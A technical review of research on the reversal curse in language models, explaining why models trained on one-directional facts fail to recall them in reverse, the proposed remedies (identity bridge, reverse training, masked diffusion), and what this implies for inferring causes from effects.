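*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the shorthand "A is B" is misleading. In its formulation, the training text states that A has some relation $R$ to B, and a fair test asks for A given B and the inverse relation $R^{-1}$. For example, the inverse of "mother of" is "child of". A model that simply swapped the two sides of every statement would make a different mistake. Swapping the names in "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise"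 produces a false sentence, and "A whale is a mammal" doesn't mean that every mammal is a whale.

A model might also fail a fair test because it doesn't understand that "mother of" and "child of" are inverses. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled experiments to separate this possibility from the effect of word order, and concluded that a failure to understand inverse relations does not cause the reversal curse.

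When a relation links many people to one thing, the reverse question has many correct answers. Suppose a model's training text names 1,000 people born in Princeton. Asked to name one, an ideal predictor might give each a probability of 0.001, and a test that accepts only one particular name would score it near zero. The definition by Berglund and colleagues handles this case better than an accuracy score does, because the people born in Princeton should still be more probable than people born elsewhere. Their experiment avoided the problem by giving each invented person a unique description.

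Some of the questions that Allen-Zhu and Li asked have several right answers. They drew birth dates for 100,000 people from 67,200 possibilities, so each date belongs to about 1.5 people on average. Even a perfect search from birth date to full name would pick the intended person only about half the time. The scores they found were far lower, and a question that lists all six details almost always fits just one person.

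### Recognising a name without being able to produce it

How severe the reversal curse appears depends heavily on the test. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities from the first experiment. After training on sentences that put the name first, the models were given the description and produced the right name less than 4% of the time. When the question also offered four names to choose from, they picked the right one 65% to 78% of the time. So the facts were in the weights, and the models could use them once the name was in the context.

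This doesn't contradict the original result, because a model that can see the options can start from each name and recall its description, which is the direction it learned. Options didn't help when training had put the description first. The models could then usually produce the name in answer to an open question, but their choices among four options were close to chance. Lin and colleagues connect this to a tendency in the models to begin recall from names.

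### Models from 2025 and 2026

Controlled tests still find the effect in newer models. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts stated in one direction, including facts about parents and children, people and their descriptions, and other relations. Qwen-3.5-4B, a reasoning-oriented model with 4 billion parameters, scored between 81% and 100% in the direction it had learned and between 0% and 3% in reverse. LLaMA-3.1, with 8 billion parameters, scored 15.9% on one reversed test and below 7% on the others.

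In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) showed their models most of the other facts in both directions. One of their datasets had 20 relations among 1,000 invented entities, with each fact stated forwards and backwards, for a total of 40,000 sequences. They withheld 200 of the reversed sequences from training. A small model trained from scratch to predict the next token still scored near zero on those 200. Gemma-3 4B, a Google model from 2025, did as badly on three other datasets, one of which used the invented celebrities. This is a harder test of the claim than the original 30 facts in both orders, because the models had ample opportunity to learn that the relations were reversible.

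Reasoning before answering helps somewhat. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) trained a model to generate candidate names and check each one against the information it recalled about that person. The model answered some reversed questions about the invented celebrities correctly, but putting the facts in the prompt worked better.

In models that people use, the gap on real facts is much smaller. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, they asked a direct question about the item that came later in the article, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and a reverse question about the earlier item, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it usually answered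 both kinds of question correctly. Without reasoning first, frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro failed this test on 25% to 33% of the facts, so they could answer the reverse questions for about two-thirds or more. The models still did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, except when they could choose from a list of answers. Reasoning narrowed the gap on open questions.

These scores don't show that GPT-5 can reverse a fact it has read in only one order. The web repeats many Wikipedia facts in both orders, and Berglund and colleagues had expected such repetition to hide the curse except for rarely mentioned facts. Calderon and colleagues found that obscure facts were especially hard to recall, although they didn't know what the models had read. The autoregressive models that Jeon, Coda-Forno and their colleagues fine-tuned had at most 8 billion parameters, so their results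 don't settle the question for much larger models. Size alone seems unlikely to remove the effect, since GPT-3 did no better with 175 billion parameters than with 350 million.

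## Why does the reversal curse happen, and what removes it?

Training a model to produce B after reading A doesn't necessarily change the weights it would use to produce A after reading B. For example, suppose a very small model learns two facts, "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Clara's husband is Dan", each represented as a pair of names. The model has a separate weight for every combination of a name it reads and a name it might predict. After reading a name, it converts that name's four weights into probabilities for the next name. All the weights start at zero, so each name initially has a probability of 0.25.

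For each fact, a training step raises the weight of the right name and lowers the weights of the other three. The table shows the weights after one step of size 1.

| Name to predict | After reading Alice | After reading Clara | After reading Bob | After reading Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Clara | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

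The probability of Bob after Alice has risen from 0.25 to 0.48, and more steps will bring it close to 1. But training never requires a prediction after Bob or Dan, so their columns stay at zero and the probability of Alice after Bob remains 0.25, however long training continues.

Jeon and colleagues prove this for any vocabulary, building on a 2024 analysis by Hanlin Zhu and colleagues, who called the effect weight asymmetry. In ordinary text, the model would also have to predict whatever follows "Bob", such as a full stop. This would change Bob's column, but it wouldn't make the model more likely to predict "Alice" after "Bob".

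This toy model has a separate weight for each pair of names. In a real transformer, these weights come from multiplying matrices that all pairs share, so learning one pair could in principle affect another.

### The zero margin in a one-layer transformer

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, analysed a one-layer transformer with shared matrices. It reads a name and a relation, gives them equal attention and predicts another name. Training adjusts two matrices, whose product $W$ determines the score of each possible answer. They use an earlier result that, under gradient descent, $W$ tends towards the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that score each right answer at least 1 above every wrong one. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is low when the matrix's rows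 and columns largely repeat one another.

For the two couples, their solution works out, up to an overall scale, as

$$W=\frac{1}{12}\left(\begin{array}{rr|rr|r}-1&-1&0&0&-2\\-1&-1&0&0&-2\\\hline 7&-5&0&0&2\\-5&7&0&0&2\end{array}\right)$$

The rows are the names to predict (Alice, Clara, Bob, Dan). The columns are the inputs, the same four names followed by "husband". To find Alice's husband, the model adds the "Alice" and "husband" columns. Bob, the correct answer, scores 9/12 and everyone else scores −3/12, a margin of exactly 1.

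Ma and colleagues represent "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". To find Bob's wife, the model therefore takes Bob's column and subtracts the last one. Alice and Clara both score 2/12, and Bob and Dan both score −2/12. The model has learned that the answer is one of the wives, but it can't tell which. This tie is their Theorem 3.3:

$$h_{[b,\,r_-],\,a}=0$$

Here $h$ is the margin, the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. By the theorem, the margin for the relation "wife" ($r_-$) is zero for every husband $b$ and every wrong wife $a$.

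The tie comes from the upper right block, which holds the weights for predicting wives from husbands and is all zeros. To see why it stays empty, leave out the parts of $W$ that treat all the couples alike. Each block then reduces to one number:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&g\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The 1 represents the forward fact and $g$ represents the reverse fact. The nuclear norm is $1+|g|$, so it is smallest when $g$ is zero. Learning the reverse fact would make the matrix more complicated without improving any prediction in the training data.

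### The identity bridge

Ma and colleagues found that adding sentences that link each name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", can change this. These sentences, which they call the identity bridge, contain no information about who is married to whom. But they require the model to predict Alice from Alice and Bob from Bob, which puts positive numbers on the diagonal:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&g\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

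The nuclear norm is now about 2.24 if $g$ is 0 but only 2 if $g$ is 1, because setting $g$ to 1 makes the two rows identical. The preference for a small norm, which kept the block empty before, now favours filling it. Ma and colleagues prove that the right wife then scores higher than every other name. When they trained a one-layer transformer on ten pairs, it answered all the reversed questions correctly if the identity sentences were included, but did no better than an untrained model if they were left out.

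The proof makes the model's task much easier by assuming that "wife" and "husband" already point in opposite directions, so the model doesn't have to learn that they are inverses.

Plain identity sentences did not remove the reversal curse in a real language model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about 1 billion parameters, on 100 randomly matched couples. Trained on the forward facts alone, the model scored about zero on questions such as "The wife of Bob is?". Adding "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob" didn't help, and the model then answered about 60% of these questions with the husband's own name.

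The abstract uses "The name of Alice is Alice" as an example of the method, but the widely quoted success rate of about 50% came from a different set of sentences:

- "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", repeated six times
- "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice"
- "The name of Bob is Bob"

The second sentence supplies a good part of the reverse relation. It doesn't mention Bob, so the training data still never states the marriage with his name before Alice's. But it identifies the wife of "Alice's husband", and another sentence gives his name, so the model only has to apply what it has learned about "Alice's husband" to Bob. Ma and colleagues show that this is a form of out-of-context reasoning, like learning that people who live in Japan speak Japanese and applying this to someone new who lives there. This is a real inference because the model has to connect two facts from its training,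 but it is easier than working out from "Alice's husband is Bob" alone that Bob has a wife called Alice.

The 50% accuracy also depends on name length and weight decay. The main test used names that were two tokens long. With numbers as one-token names, accuracy was close to 100%, but with three-token names such as "Catalina" it fell to 10%. Accuracy also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on the strength of weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. A parent-child version of the test also reached about 50%, so the result isn't specific to marriages.

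### Training on reversed text

A more direct remedy is to give the model text in which B comes before A. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once as written and once in reverse. The reversed copy can keep the words within a name in order, so a sentence about Tom Cruise's birth begins with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and ends with "Cruise". Reversed text is rather like a second language for the model, which has to transfer what it learns from it to normal English.

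The first test used made-up names, each several words long. The models were trained on every fact forwards and on half of the facts backwards too, then had to reverse the other half. The table shows the percentage they reversed correctly.

| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Also with all words reversed | 95.8 | 16.9 | 2.0 |
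| Also reversed in random chunks of up to three words | 100 | 100 | 79.2 |
| Also reversed with names kept whole | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Reversing the text word by word teaches the model to produce "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", which it must then put back in order. Keeping the name's words in their original order removes this step.

The method also worked on the invented celebrities from the first reversal experiments. A 7-billion-parameter model learned facts with the name first and was then tested on producing the name from the description. It succeeded 0% of the time after standard fine-tuning, 90% when the reversed training text kept names whole, and 99% when it kept random chunks of up to 25 tokens whole. Producing the description from the name was harder for facts learned with the description first. Random chunks raised the score from 4% to 70%, but keeping names whole raised it only to 6%, because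 most descriptions are not names and so still had their words reversed.

In a test on biographies of 100,000 invented people, the model had to recall a person's full name from their details. When the question gave all six details, keeping names whole in the reversed text raised accuracy from 0% to 99%. When it gave only the birth date, accuracy stayed at 0%. Shared birth dates can't fully explain this, since a perfect search by birth date would find the right person about half the time. Golovneva and colleagues think the model links the name to all the details jointly, because all of them come before the name in a reversed biography.

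The gains on real facts were much smaller. Golovneva and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch and asked them to name a celebrity when given one of the celebrity's parents, with ten attempts per question. A standard model trained on 2 trillion tokens succeeded 3.9% of the time, compared with 10.4% for a model trained on half as much text, but in both directions. In that second model's data, names stayed whole in only 5% of the reversed text, because finding them all takes a lot of computation.

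Reverse training does little harm to performance on ordinary tasks. On nine standard benchmarks, a model trained with random-chunk reversal averaged 48.8%, compared with 49.4% for a standard model trained with the same amount of computation and 47.5% for one trained on the same text only forwards. Reverse training is therefore more attractive when text is scarce than when computation is scarce.

Reverse training adds the missing direction to the training, so Bob's column in the toy model changes too. It doesn't teach a model to infer "B is A" from "A is B".

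### Masked and diffusion models

Masked training can also require the missing prediction without reversing the text. To fill in the blank in "[blank]'s husband is Bob", the model must predict Alice from Bob. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, from scratch. During training, LLaDA learns to restore tokens hidden at random. To write an answer, it starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds.

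Nie and colleagues tested models, without further training, on 496 pairs of consecutive lines from famous Chinese poems. They gave the models one line and asked for the next (forward) or the previous one (reversed). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Forward | Reversed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA (8B) | 48.8 | 42.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 75.9 | 38.0 | 37.9 |
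| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 34.3 | 48.4 |

LLaDA has by far the smallest gap, but mostly because it does much worse in the forward direction. On the reversed task, it leads GPT-4o by 8 points but Qwen2.5 by only 4, which could easily be chance with 496 questions. The models also learned from different data. The result fits the idea that masked training treats the two directions more evenly, but it's weak evidence that such training makes a model much better at recalling facts in reverse.

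Jeon and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, fine-tuning several models on facts in one direction. On one set of relations, LLaDA scored 92.3% forwards and 81.5% in reverse, while the three autoregressive models scored under 3% in reverse. On facts about parents and children, LLaDA scored 48.3% or 43.7% in reverse, depending on which direction it had learned.

Filling in "[blank] is B" doesn't fully explain this success. The blank comes before B in training but after it in the question "B is [blank]", so the model must use what it learned in a different arrangement. Jeon and colleagues offer a theory of why it can. In a one-layer masked model, seeing B at position $j$ adds the following amount to the score of A at a blank in position $i$:

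$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

$Y_{A,B}$ is the strength of B as evidence for A, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from the blank to B. In most modern models, position affects $\alpha_{i,j}$ but not $Y_{A,B}$. Training on "[blank] is B" therefore raises the same $Y_{A,B}$ that the model uses to fill in "B is [blank]". Training an autoregressive model on "A is B" raises $Y_{B,A}$ instead.

The evidence helps only if the model still attends from the blank to B when B is on the blank's other side. Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores in the two arrangements tend to rise and fall together, but for the most common way of encoding position, their proof relies on a statistical assumption that they haven't shown to hold in real models.

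Jeon and colleagues tested the theory by changing how a one-layer model encodes position. With sequences of ten tokens, the model scored 11.5% in reverse when position was part of the stored evidence, and 43.1% with the most common modern method, which keeps position out of that evidence. It scored 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adjusts attention according to distance. An autoregressive model of similar size scored 0%. These results support the theory well in small models. In LLaDA, the researchers found the patterns they expected in attention and training, but a model with many layers could produce these patterns in other ways. The theory also doesn't explain how a model learns that "child" is the inverse of "parent".

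### Diffusion models still show the effect

He, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *DiffER* that LLaDA can still fail badly on reversed facts. They trained it on statements like "A's parent is B", then on questions and answers about the same facts. It answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92.00% of the time. When the question was reversed, it answered "Who is B's child?" correctly 46.73% of the time and "Whose parent is B?" 24.92% of the time.

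Not all of this drop comes from the change of direction. The question "Whose child is A?" also asks for the parent, in new words, and the model answered it correctly only 24.45% of the time. Some of the people were real, such as Johnny Depp and his daughter, so LLaDA may also have learned about them earlier.

LLaDA's accuracy on facts about companies and their chief executives depended on the direction of the question. It scored 83.74% on the question it was trained on and 77.78% on a reworded version, but under 0.4% on both reversed questions.

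The training method may explain much of this. In the second stage, He and colleagues hid only the answers, so the model always predicted B from A. They trained it on these questions 50 times, after only three passes through the original statements with random tokens hidden. Most of the masked model's training was therefore in one direction, much like an autoregressive model's.

A remedy from He and colleagues hides whole names at once, adds some reversed facts and trains the model to name the inverse relation. It raised the two reversed scores on parents and children to 49.83% and 26.31%, and those on companies to just under 3%. These gains are small, especially since the method included both directions for 200 of the roughly 1,500 facts about parents and children.

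### What the model has to predict

Coda-Forno and colleagues examined which part of masked training counters the reversal curse. They write a fact as "A > B" and its reverse as "B < A". They compared ordinary masked training, in which the model fills a gap using the text on both sides, with a method for autoregressive models. The second method gives the model each fact twice, first with a gap and then in full, as in "[blank] > B, A > B". To predict A in the second copy, the model has to use the B in the first.

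They then repeated the training without ever hiding the source. The table shows how often the models reversed facts they had seen only forwards.

| Dataset | Masked model | Autoregressive model with gaps | Either, with the source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

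Even a model that can look in both directions must therefore be trained to predict A when A is hidden, because seeing A and B together is not enough. In the autoregressive version, the model still has to predict A when A is never hidden, but it can copy A from the first statement of the fact.

In the tests with invented symbols, Coda-Forno and colleagues also varied which parts they hid. The autoregressive model always had some success if they hid the source some of the time. The masked model succeeded reliably only when they hid both the source and the target.

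A model can also fail in the forward direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked model on "A > B" without ever hiding B, and it scored 0% when they asked it to complete "A > [blank]". This closely matches the two-couple example, where the model improves only at the predictions it is trained to make. A masked model can therefore have the same problem as an autoregressive one.

### One stored fact or two?

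A model that answers in both directions might have a single representation of the fact or a separate one for each direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues favour separate representations. They measured the model's internal state just before it answered and found that the states for a fact and its reverse were far apart.

They also looked for a consistent step from a fact to its reverse, but found no sign of a general operation for reversing facts. For each fact, they subtracted the model's state for the reverse from its state for the fact, and did the same with another fact in place of the reverse. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two kinds of difference apart. With the autoregressive model, the probe did no better than chance when the other fact was unrelated. With the masked model, it mostly failed when the other fact had the same source.

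The distances in these tests are averages over only 20 facts. The tests also compare states from just before the model produces B in one case and A in the other, so the states would probably differ even if both answers drew on a shared representation elsewhere in the network. A linear probe can also miss a more complicated relationship, as Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge.

Storing the two directions in separate entries is compatible with Jeon and colleagues' theory of shared storage. The prompts "[blank] is B" and "B is [blank]" share the entry $Y_{A,B}$, since A fills the blank in both. Producing B from A uses a different entry, $Y_{B,A}$. Masked training can strengthen both entries because it sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B.

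### Is it an inherent limit of autoregressive models?

Ma and colleagues say their result challenges the view that the reversal curse is a fundamental limit of autoregressive models. They are right that the architecture doesn't prevent a model from answering reversed questions. Reverse training had already shown this, and their method shows it without reversing any text.

There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that an autoregressive model can learn the reverse of a fact from forward statements alone. In both the two-couple example and Ma and colleagues' theorem, forward facts leave the right answer tied with wrong ones. Golovneva and colleagues' standard models scored 0% even after training on half of the facts in both directions, which led them to doubt that larger models alone would solve the problem. The identity sentences that worked in a real language model included "The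 wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which states the reverse relation but refers to Bob as "Alice's husband".

The reversal curse also depends on the training objective, not just on data and optimisation, because the objective determines which predictions a model learns from the data. An autoregressive model that reads "Alice's husband is Bob" is trained to predict Bob from Alice, but not Alice from Bob. A masked model is trained on both predictions if each name is masked while the other is visible. Otherwise, it fails like an autoregressive one. The best-supported explanation is therefore that a model learns to recall A from B only if its training has required it to predict A from B, or from something that identifies B.

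This explanation may be incomplete. It doesn't account for the large effect of name length in Ma and colleagues' experiment. They also mention a conjecture by Boshi Wang and Huan Sun that models represent the same thing inconsistently in different contexts and mix up the representations of different things. If so, some models might fail to reverse a fact even after suitable practice.

### Working forwards to find the answer

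A model can sometimes answer a reversed question without having learned the reverse fact, by proposing candidates and checking each one using only the forward facts it learned in training. If asked for Bob's wife, it could propose Clara, recall that her husband is Dan, and reject her. It could then propose Alice, recall that her husband is Bob, and give her as the answer.

This is Bayes's theorem applied one candidate at a time:

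$$P(\text{Alice}\mid\text{Bob})\propto P(\text{Bob}\mid\text{Alice})\,P(\text{Alice})$$

The model's weights store the likelihood, but the model has to search for candidates in its written reasoning. Ma and colleagues' one-layer model gave the two wives the highest scores, so it would at least have generated the right kind of candidate.

The evidence that this works is encouraging but limited. The 2026 study *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* trained a model to search in this way, and the model answered some reversed questions about the invented celebrities. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning also narrowed the gap between direct and reverse questions in frontier models, though they didn't know in which order the facts appeared in the models' training data. Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice results fit the same explanation, since the options give the model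 its candidates.

The reasoning-oriented Qwen-3.5-4B scored near zero in the reversed direction, but Jeon and colleagues limited its output to 32 tokens, which left almost no room to propose and check names. The result therefore doesn't settle whether doing so would help.

The main difficulty is finding the right candidate. To identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a model could go through famous actors and recall each one's mother, and it would probably reach Tom Cruise fairly soon. If the answer were one of the 100,000 people in the invented biographies, and nothing in the question narrowed the search, the model would have to check about 50,000 names on average. The search fails if the model never generates the right name, or if it can't recall the forward fact after generating it.

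## Does the reversal curse show that models cannot infer causes from effects?

Suppose a model has read many times that the collapse of the Orlen dam caused the Brask flood (both invented), always in that order. It can say what the collapse caused, but it can only guess what caused the flood. A person who had learned the same fact could answer both questions, because they would know something about the events themselves. The model seems to have stored the order of the words instead.

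The reversal curse is a serious objection because diagnosis uses causal knowledge in reverse. A model that has learned how often dams collapse, and what happens when they do, has a prior and a likelihood. If it still can't name a collapse as the probable cause of a flood, it can't combine them as Bayes's theorem requires. The reversal curse could also explain away a model's successes. A model that names frost as the cause of burst pipes may only be completing a familiar sentence from its training data, such as "the pipes burst because of the frost". In experiments by Berglund and colleagues, paraphrases, larger models and examples of facts in both orders all failed to remove the curse, so it doesn't look like a simple lack of training.

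But the reversal curse depends on the order of words in the training text, which can differ from the order of events. If the model had only read that the Brask flood resulted from the collapse of the Orlen dam, it could name the cause of the flood but not the effect of the collapse. Text that states the outcome first constantly gives a model practice at going from effect to cause, and the experiments with hidden and visible sources suggest that this practice is what it needs.

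When a model reads text that gives the outcome first, the effect is already in the context, and models can easily reverse a statement that is in their prompt. This only partly answers the objection from the reversal curse, because explaining the effect also requires causal knowledge stored in the weights. A model that learned this knowledge only from cause to effect might still fail to use it.

### Where backward inference should be strong or weak

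If practice explains the difference, models should infer causes well when their training texts often describe the effect first, and badly when those texts always put the cause first. For example, an encyclopedia entry names a disease and then lists its symptoms, while some case reports describe the symptoms before naming the disease. A model should therefore diagnose a disease more accurately if its training data includes many such case reports than if it includes only encyclopedia entries on that disease.

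A direct test could train a model on descriptions of invented diseases, half with the disease first and half with the symptoms first, and then have it diagnose new patients. Allen-Zhu and Li ran a similar experiment with invented biographies, using names in place of diseases and personal details in place of symptoms. Their models could find a name from the details only if some of the details had come before the name in training, as the prediction implies.

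Those biographies were arbitrary, so the models could only memorise them, but many causes follow from general rules. Frost bursts pipes because water expands when it freezes. A model that has learned this from other texts might infer the frost from the burst pipes, even if it has never read a text that mentions the pipes before the frost. The prediction could therefore hold for isolated facts but fail for causes that a model can work out.

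### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on a set of documents or put the same documents in its prompt. They then measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer and to several wrong ones, without showing it the options.

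One test used the invented celebrities from the original reversal experiments. The 3,600 training examples always put the name before the description for one group of celebrities, and used both orders for another group. The model was given descriptions of celebrities from the first group and had to name them, with three other celebrities' names as the wrong answers. It was nearly always right when the whole dataset was in its prompt, but its accuracy was close to zero after fine-tuning.

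Guessing among four names would score 25%, so the fine-tuned model was much worse than chance. Lampinen and colleagues found that it always preferred names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description. This bias could have hidden a small improvement in the probability of the right name. Lin and colleagues' models did far better with these celebrities when the four names appeared in the question, so having the name in the context seems to account for much of the difference.

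Putting facts in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning when the facts used invented words. In another dataset, the model read 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the unfamiliar words made a long prompt harder to use. When they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model's accuracy with the facts in its prompt fell considerably.

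Lampinen and colleagues' most realistic dataset described the properties of 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. The structure came from the real world, but nonsense words replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives. On this dataset, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, at a rate above chance. They suggest that other facts in the articles helped. If a model has learned that birds include eagles, and has also read that eagles have wings, it can use the wings to infer that eagles are birds.

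This exception matters for causes because facts about them usually belong to a larger body of knowledge. Texts about frost also mention ice, cold nights and plumbers, and any of these could connect a burst pipe to frost. The original reversal experiments used invented, isolated facts that lacked such connections. They were good tests of whether a model can reverse a single statement, but they show less about how it uses knowledge of a familiar subject.

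Lampinen and colleagues also had a language model read the training documents in its prompt and write down what followed from them, including reversals. Fine-tuning on these inferences along with the original documents brought accuracy on the celebrities close to what the model achieved with the documents in its prompt. In several tests with the articles about categories, fine-tuning this way did better than prompting. The original documents already contained the information, but fine-tuning made use of it only after it was written out in the needed direction. When people write about an outcome first and then its cause, they may likewise provide the text that models need to learn to infer causes from effects.

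The experiments used only Gemini 1.5 Flash and a smaller version of it, and on some tests the smaller model did worse with the documents in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning. The tests required restatements and short logical deductions. Reversing a statement in the prompt is much easier than working out an unstated cause, so a high score on these tests doesn't show that a model can infer causes.

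### Hidden causes scattered across documents

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer something that no document states. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and five unknown places with names such as "City 50337". One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. A single distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around Sydney, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third can decide between them. The correct answer, Paris, explains all the distances, but the training data never identified City 50337 as Paris.

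Each document contained one distance or direction, and every known city was at least 2,000 km from the unknown city, so the model couldn't answer by naming a nearby city. When asked which city the number stood for, the fine-tuned models gave the right name 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They also gave the right local food an average probability of 57% when the other four options came from nearby countries.

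Putting up to 200 of these documents in the prompt instead gave results no better than the baseline. Lampinen and colleagues found the opposite, so information in the prompt is not always easier to use than information in the weights. The model had to locate a city by combining many distances without writing out its steps, whereas reversing a statement requires finding only one sentence. Treutlein and colleagues also chose their tasks to demonstrate learning across documents and did not try to get the best results from prompts.

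In another task, which bears more directly on reversed order, they trained GPT-3.5 on the outputs of 19 simple functions, such as $x+14$, each given a meaningless name. The input always came before the output, and training never required the models to predict an input. Yet the models could state many of the functions and work out which input would give a particular output. With $x+14$, for example, an output of 20 requires an input of 6.

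A model that had stored only pairs of numbers in their original order should fail to invert the functions. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse didn't apply because the functions were simple rules instead of arbitrary links between new names, and because the model had already learned how to invert functions in its earlier training. The result is a clear exception to the prediction that backward inference will be weak wherever training gives only the forward order. It is also limited evidence against the claim that models store only word order, since in this task they had learned a rule and could apply it in a direction they hadn't practised.

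The method was unreliable even on easy problems. The models defined $x-1$ correctly about 65% of the time but showed no ability to define $x+5$, often answering $x+1$, $x+2$ or $x+3$ instead. Yet they could define some functions with large constants, such as $x+883$. Treutlein and colleagues couldn't explain the difference and warned that results for individual functions are noisy.

Strong priors also caused errors. When the unknown city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Treutlein and colleagues therefore used only large, famous cities in the main experiment, so the 56% figure is probably higher than it would be for cities in general. GPT-4's errors with ciphers had a similar cause.

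In a third task, the models had to learn from individual flips how biased some coins were. They usually learned which way a coin was biased but exaggerated the amount, giving heads a probability above 0.9 for a coin that landed heads 80% of the time. Log loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the true frequency, so the models were failing at the training task itself. The researchers suspected that the models' earlier training or OpenAI's fine-tuning service caused the exaggeration.

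GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. In later experiments, models also seem to pick up the common explanation for their training examples. As *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could describe its own code as insecure. Another model, trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds, began to behave more generally as if it were living in the nineteenth century. This looks like inference from effect to cause, because the period would explain the old names. But the model may only have shifted towards the style of old books, where such names tend to appear.

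### Effects on the page and causes in the weights

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model can use facts from its weights to explain what is in its prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing each of three invented chatbots, with no examples of the chatbots' replies. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels.

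They then showed the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies followed one of these patterns, and asked what its name was and how it behaved. To answer, the model had to recognise the pattern and connect it with a description from training. After one or more replies in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it had seen no replies. It gave the next most common name less than 1% of the time.

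GPT-4o failed with the other two chatbots, Albatross and Axolotl. It was even less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing replies full of words beginning with vowels than before seeing any. GPT-4o mini didn't reliably identify any of the three. Imran and colleagues note that the names Albatross and Axolotl take more tokens than Pangolin, and longer names also caused trouble in the identity-bridge experiment. But name length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o was also worse at describing how those two chatbots behave.

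A high proportion of initial vowels is easier to miss than German, so the model may have failed to notice the pattern before it needed to recall a name. Imran and colleagues also didn't compare descriptions that put the name first with ones that put the behaviour first, so their experiment can't show how much the order in training mattered.

In a second experiment, they trained GPT-4o over seven rounds on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. A model that had already been trained on the descriptions of the chatbots reached the same proportion of such words after four rounds as an ordinary model did after seven. It also called itself Axolotl more often at first, but did so less from the second round onwards and ended below its starting rate. Imran and colleagues suggest that later training may have made the model forget the earlier descriptions. The descriptions clearly helped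 the model learn the behaviour, but the names it gave itself are weaker evidence that it had inferred which chatbot it was imitating.

### Choosing an explanation when everything is in the prompt

When the prompt contains all the evidence, recall matters less, and a test can focus on the quality of the inference. Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) built matching sets of 216 abduction and 216 deduction problems in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*. In one abduction problem, the rule is that everyone who had a fun time is smiling, and the observation is that these people are smiling. The best explanation is that they had a fun time. In the matching deduction problem, the premises are the same rule and the fact that these people had a fun time, and the conclusion is that they are smiling.

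Each problem offered a statement, its opposite, and "neither" as possible answers. Without worked examples, GPT-4 scored 41.67% on abduction and 72.22% on deduction. The table separates the 108 problems in each set that had a correct explanation or conclusion from the 108 whose answer was "neither". The percentages combine results that Abe and colleagues report for smaller groups.

| Model | Abduction, explanation available | Abduction, answer is "neither" | Deduction, conclusion available | Deduction, answer is "neither" |
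|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 83% | 0% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-4, eight examples | 55% | 3% | 97% | 94% |
| Llama-3-70B, no examples | 73% | 1% | 85% | 21% |
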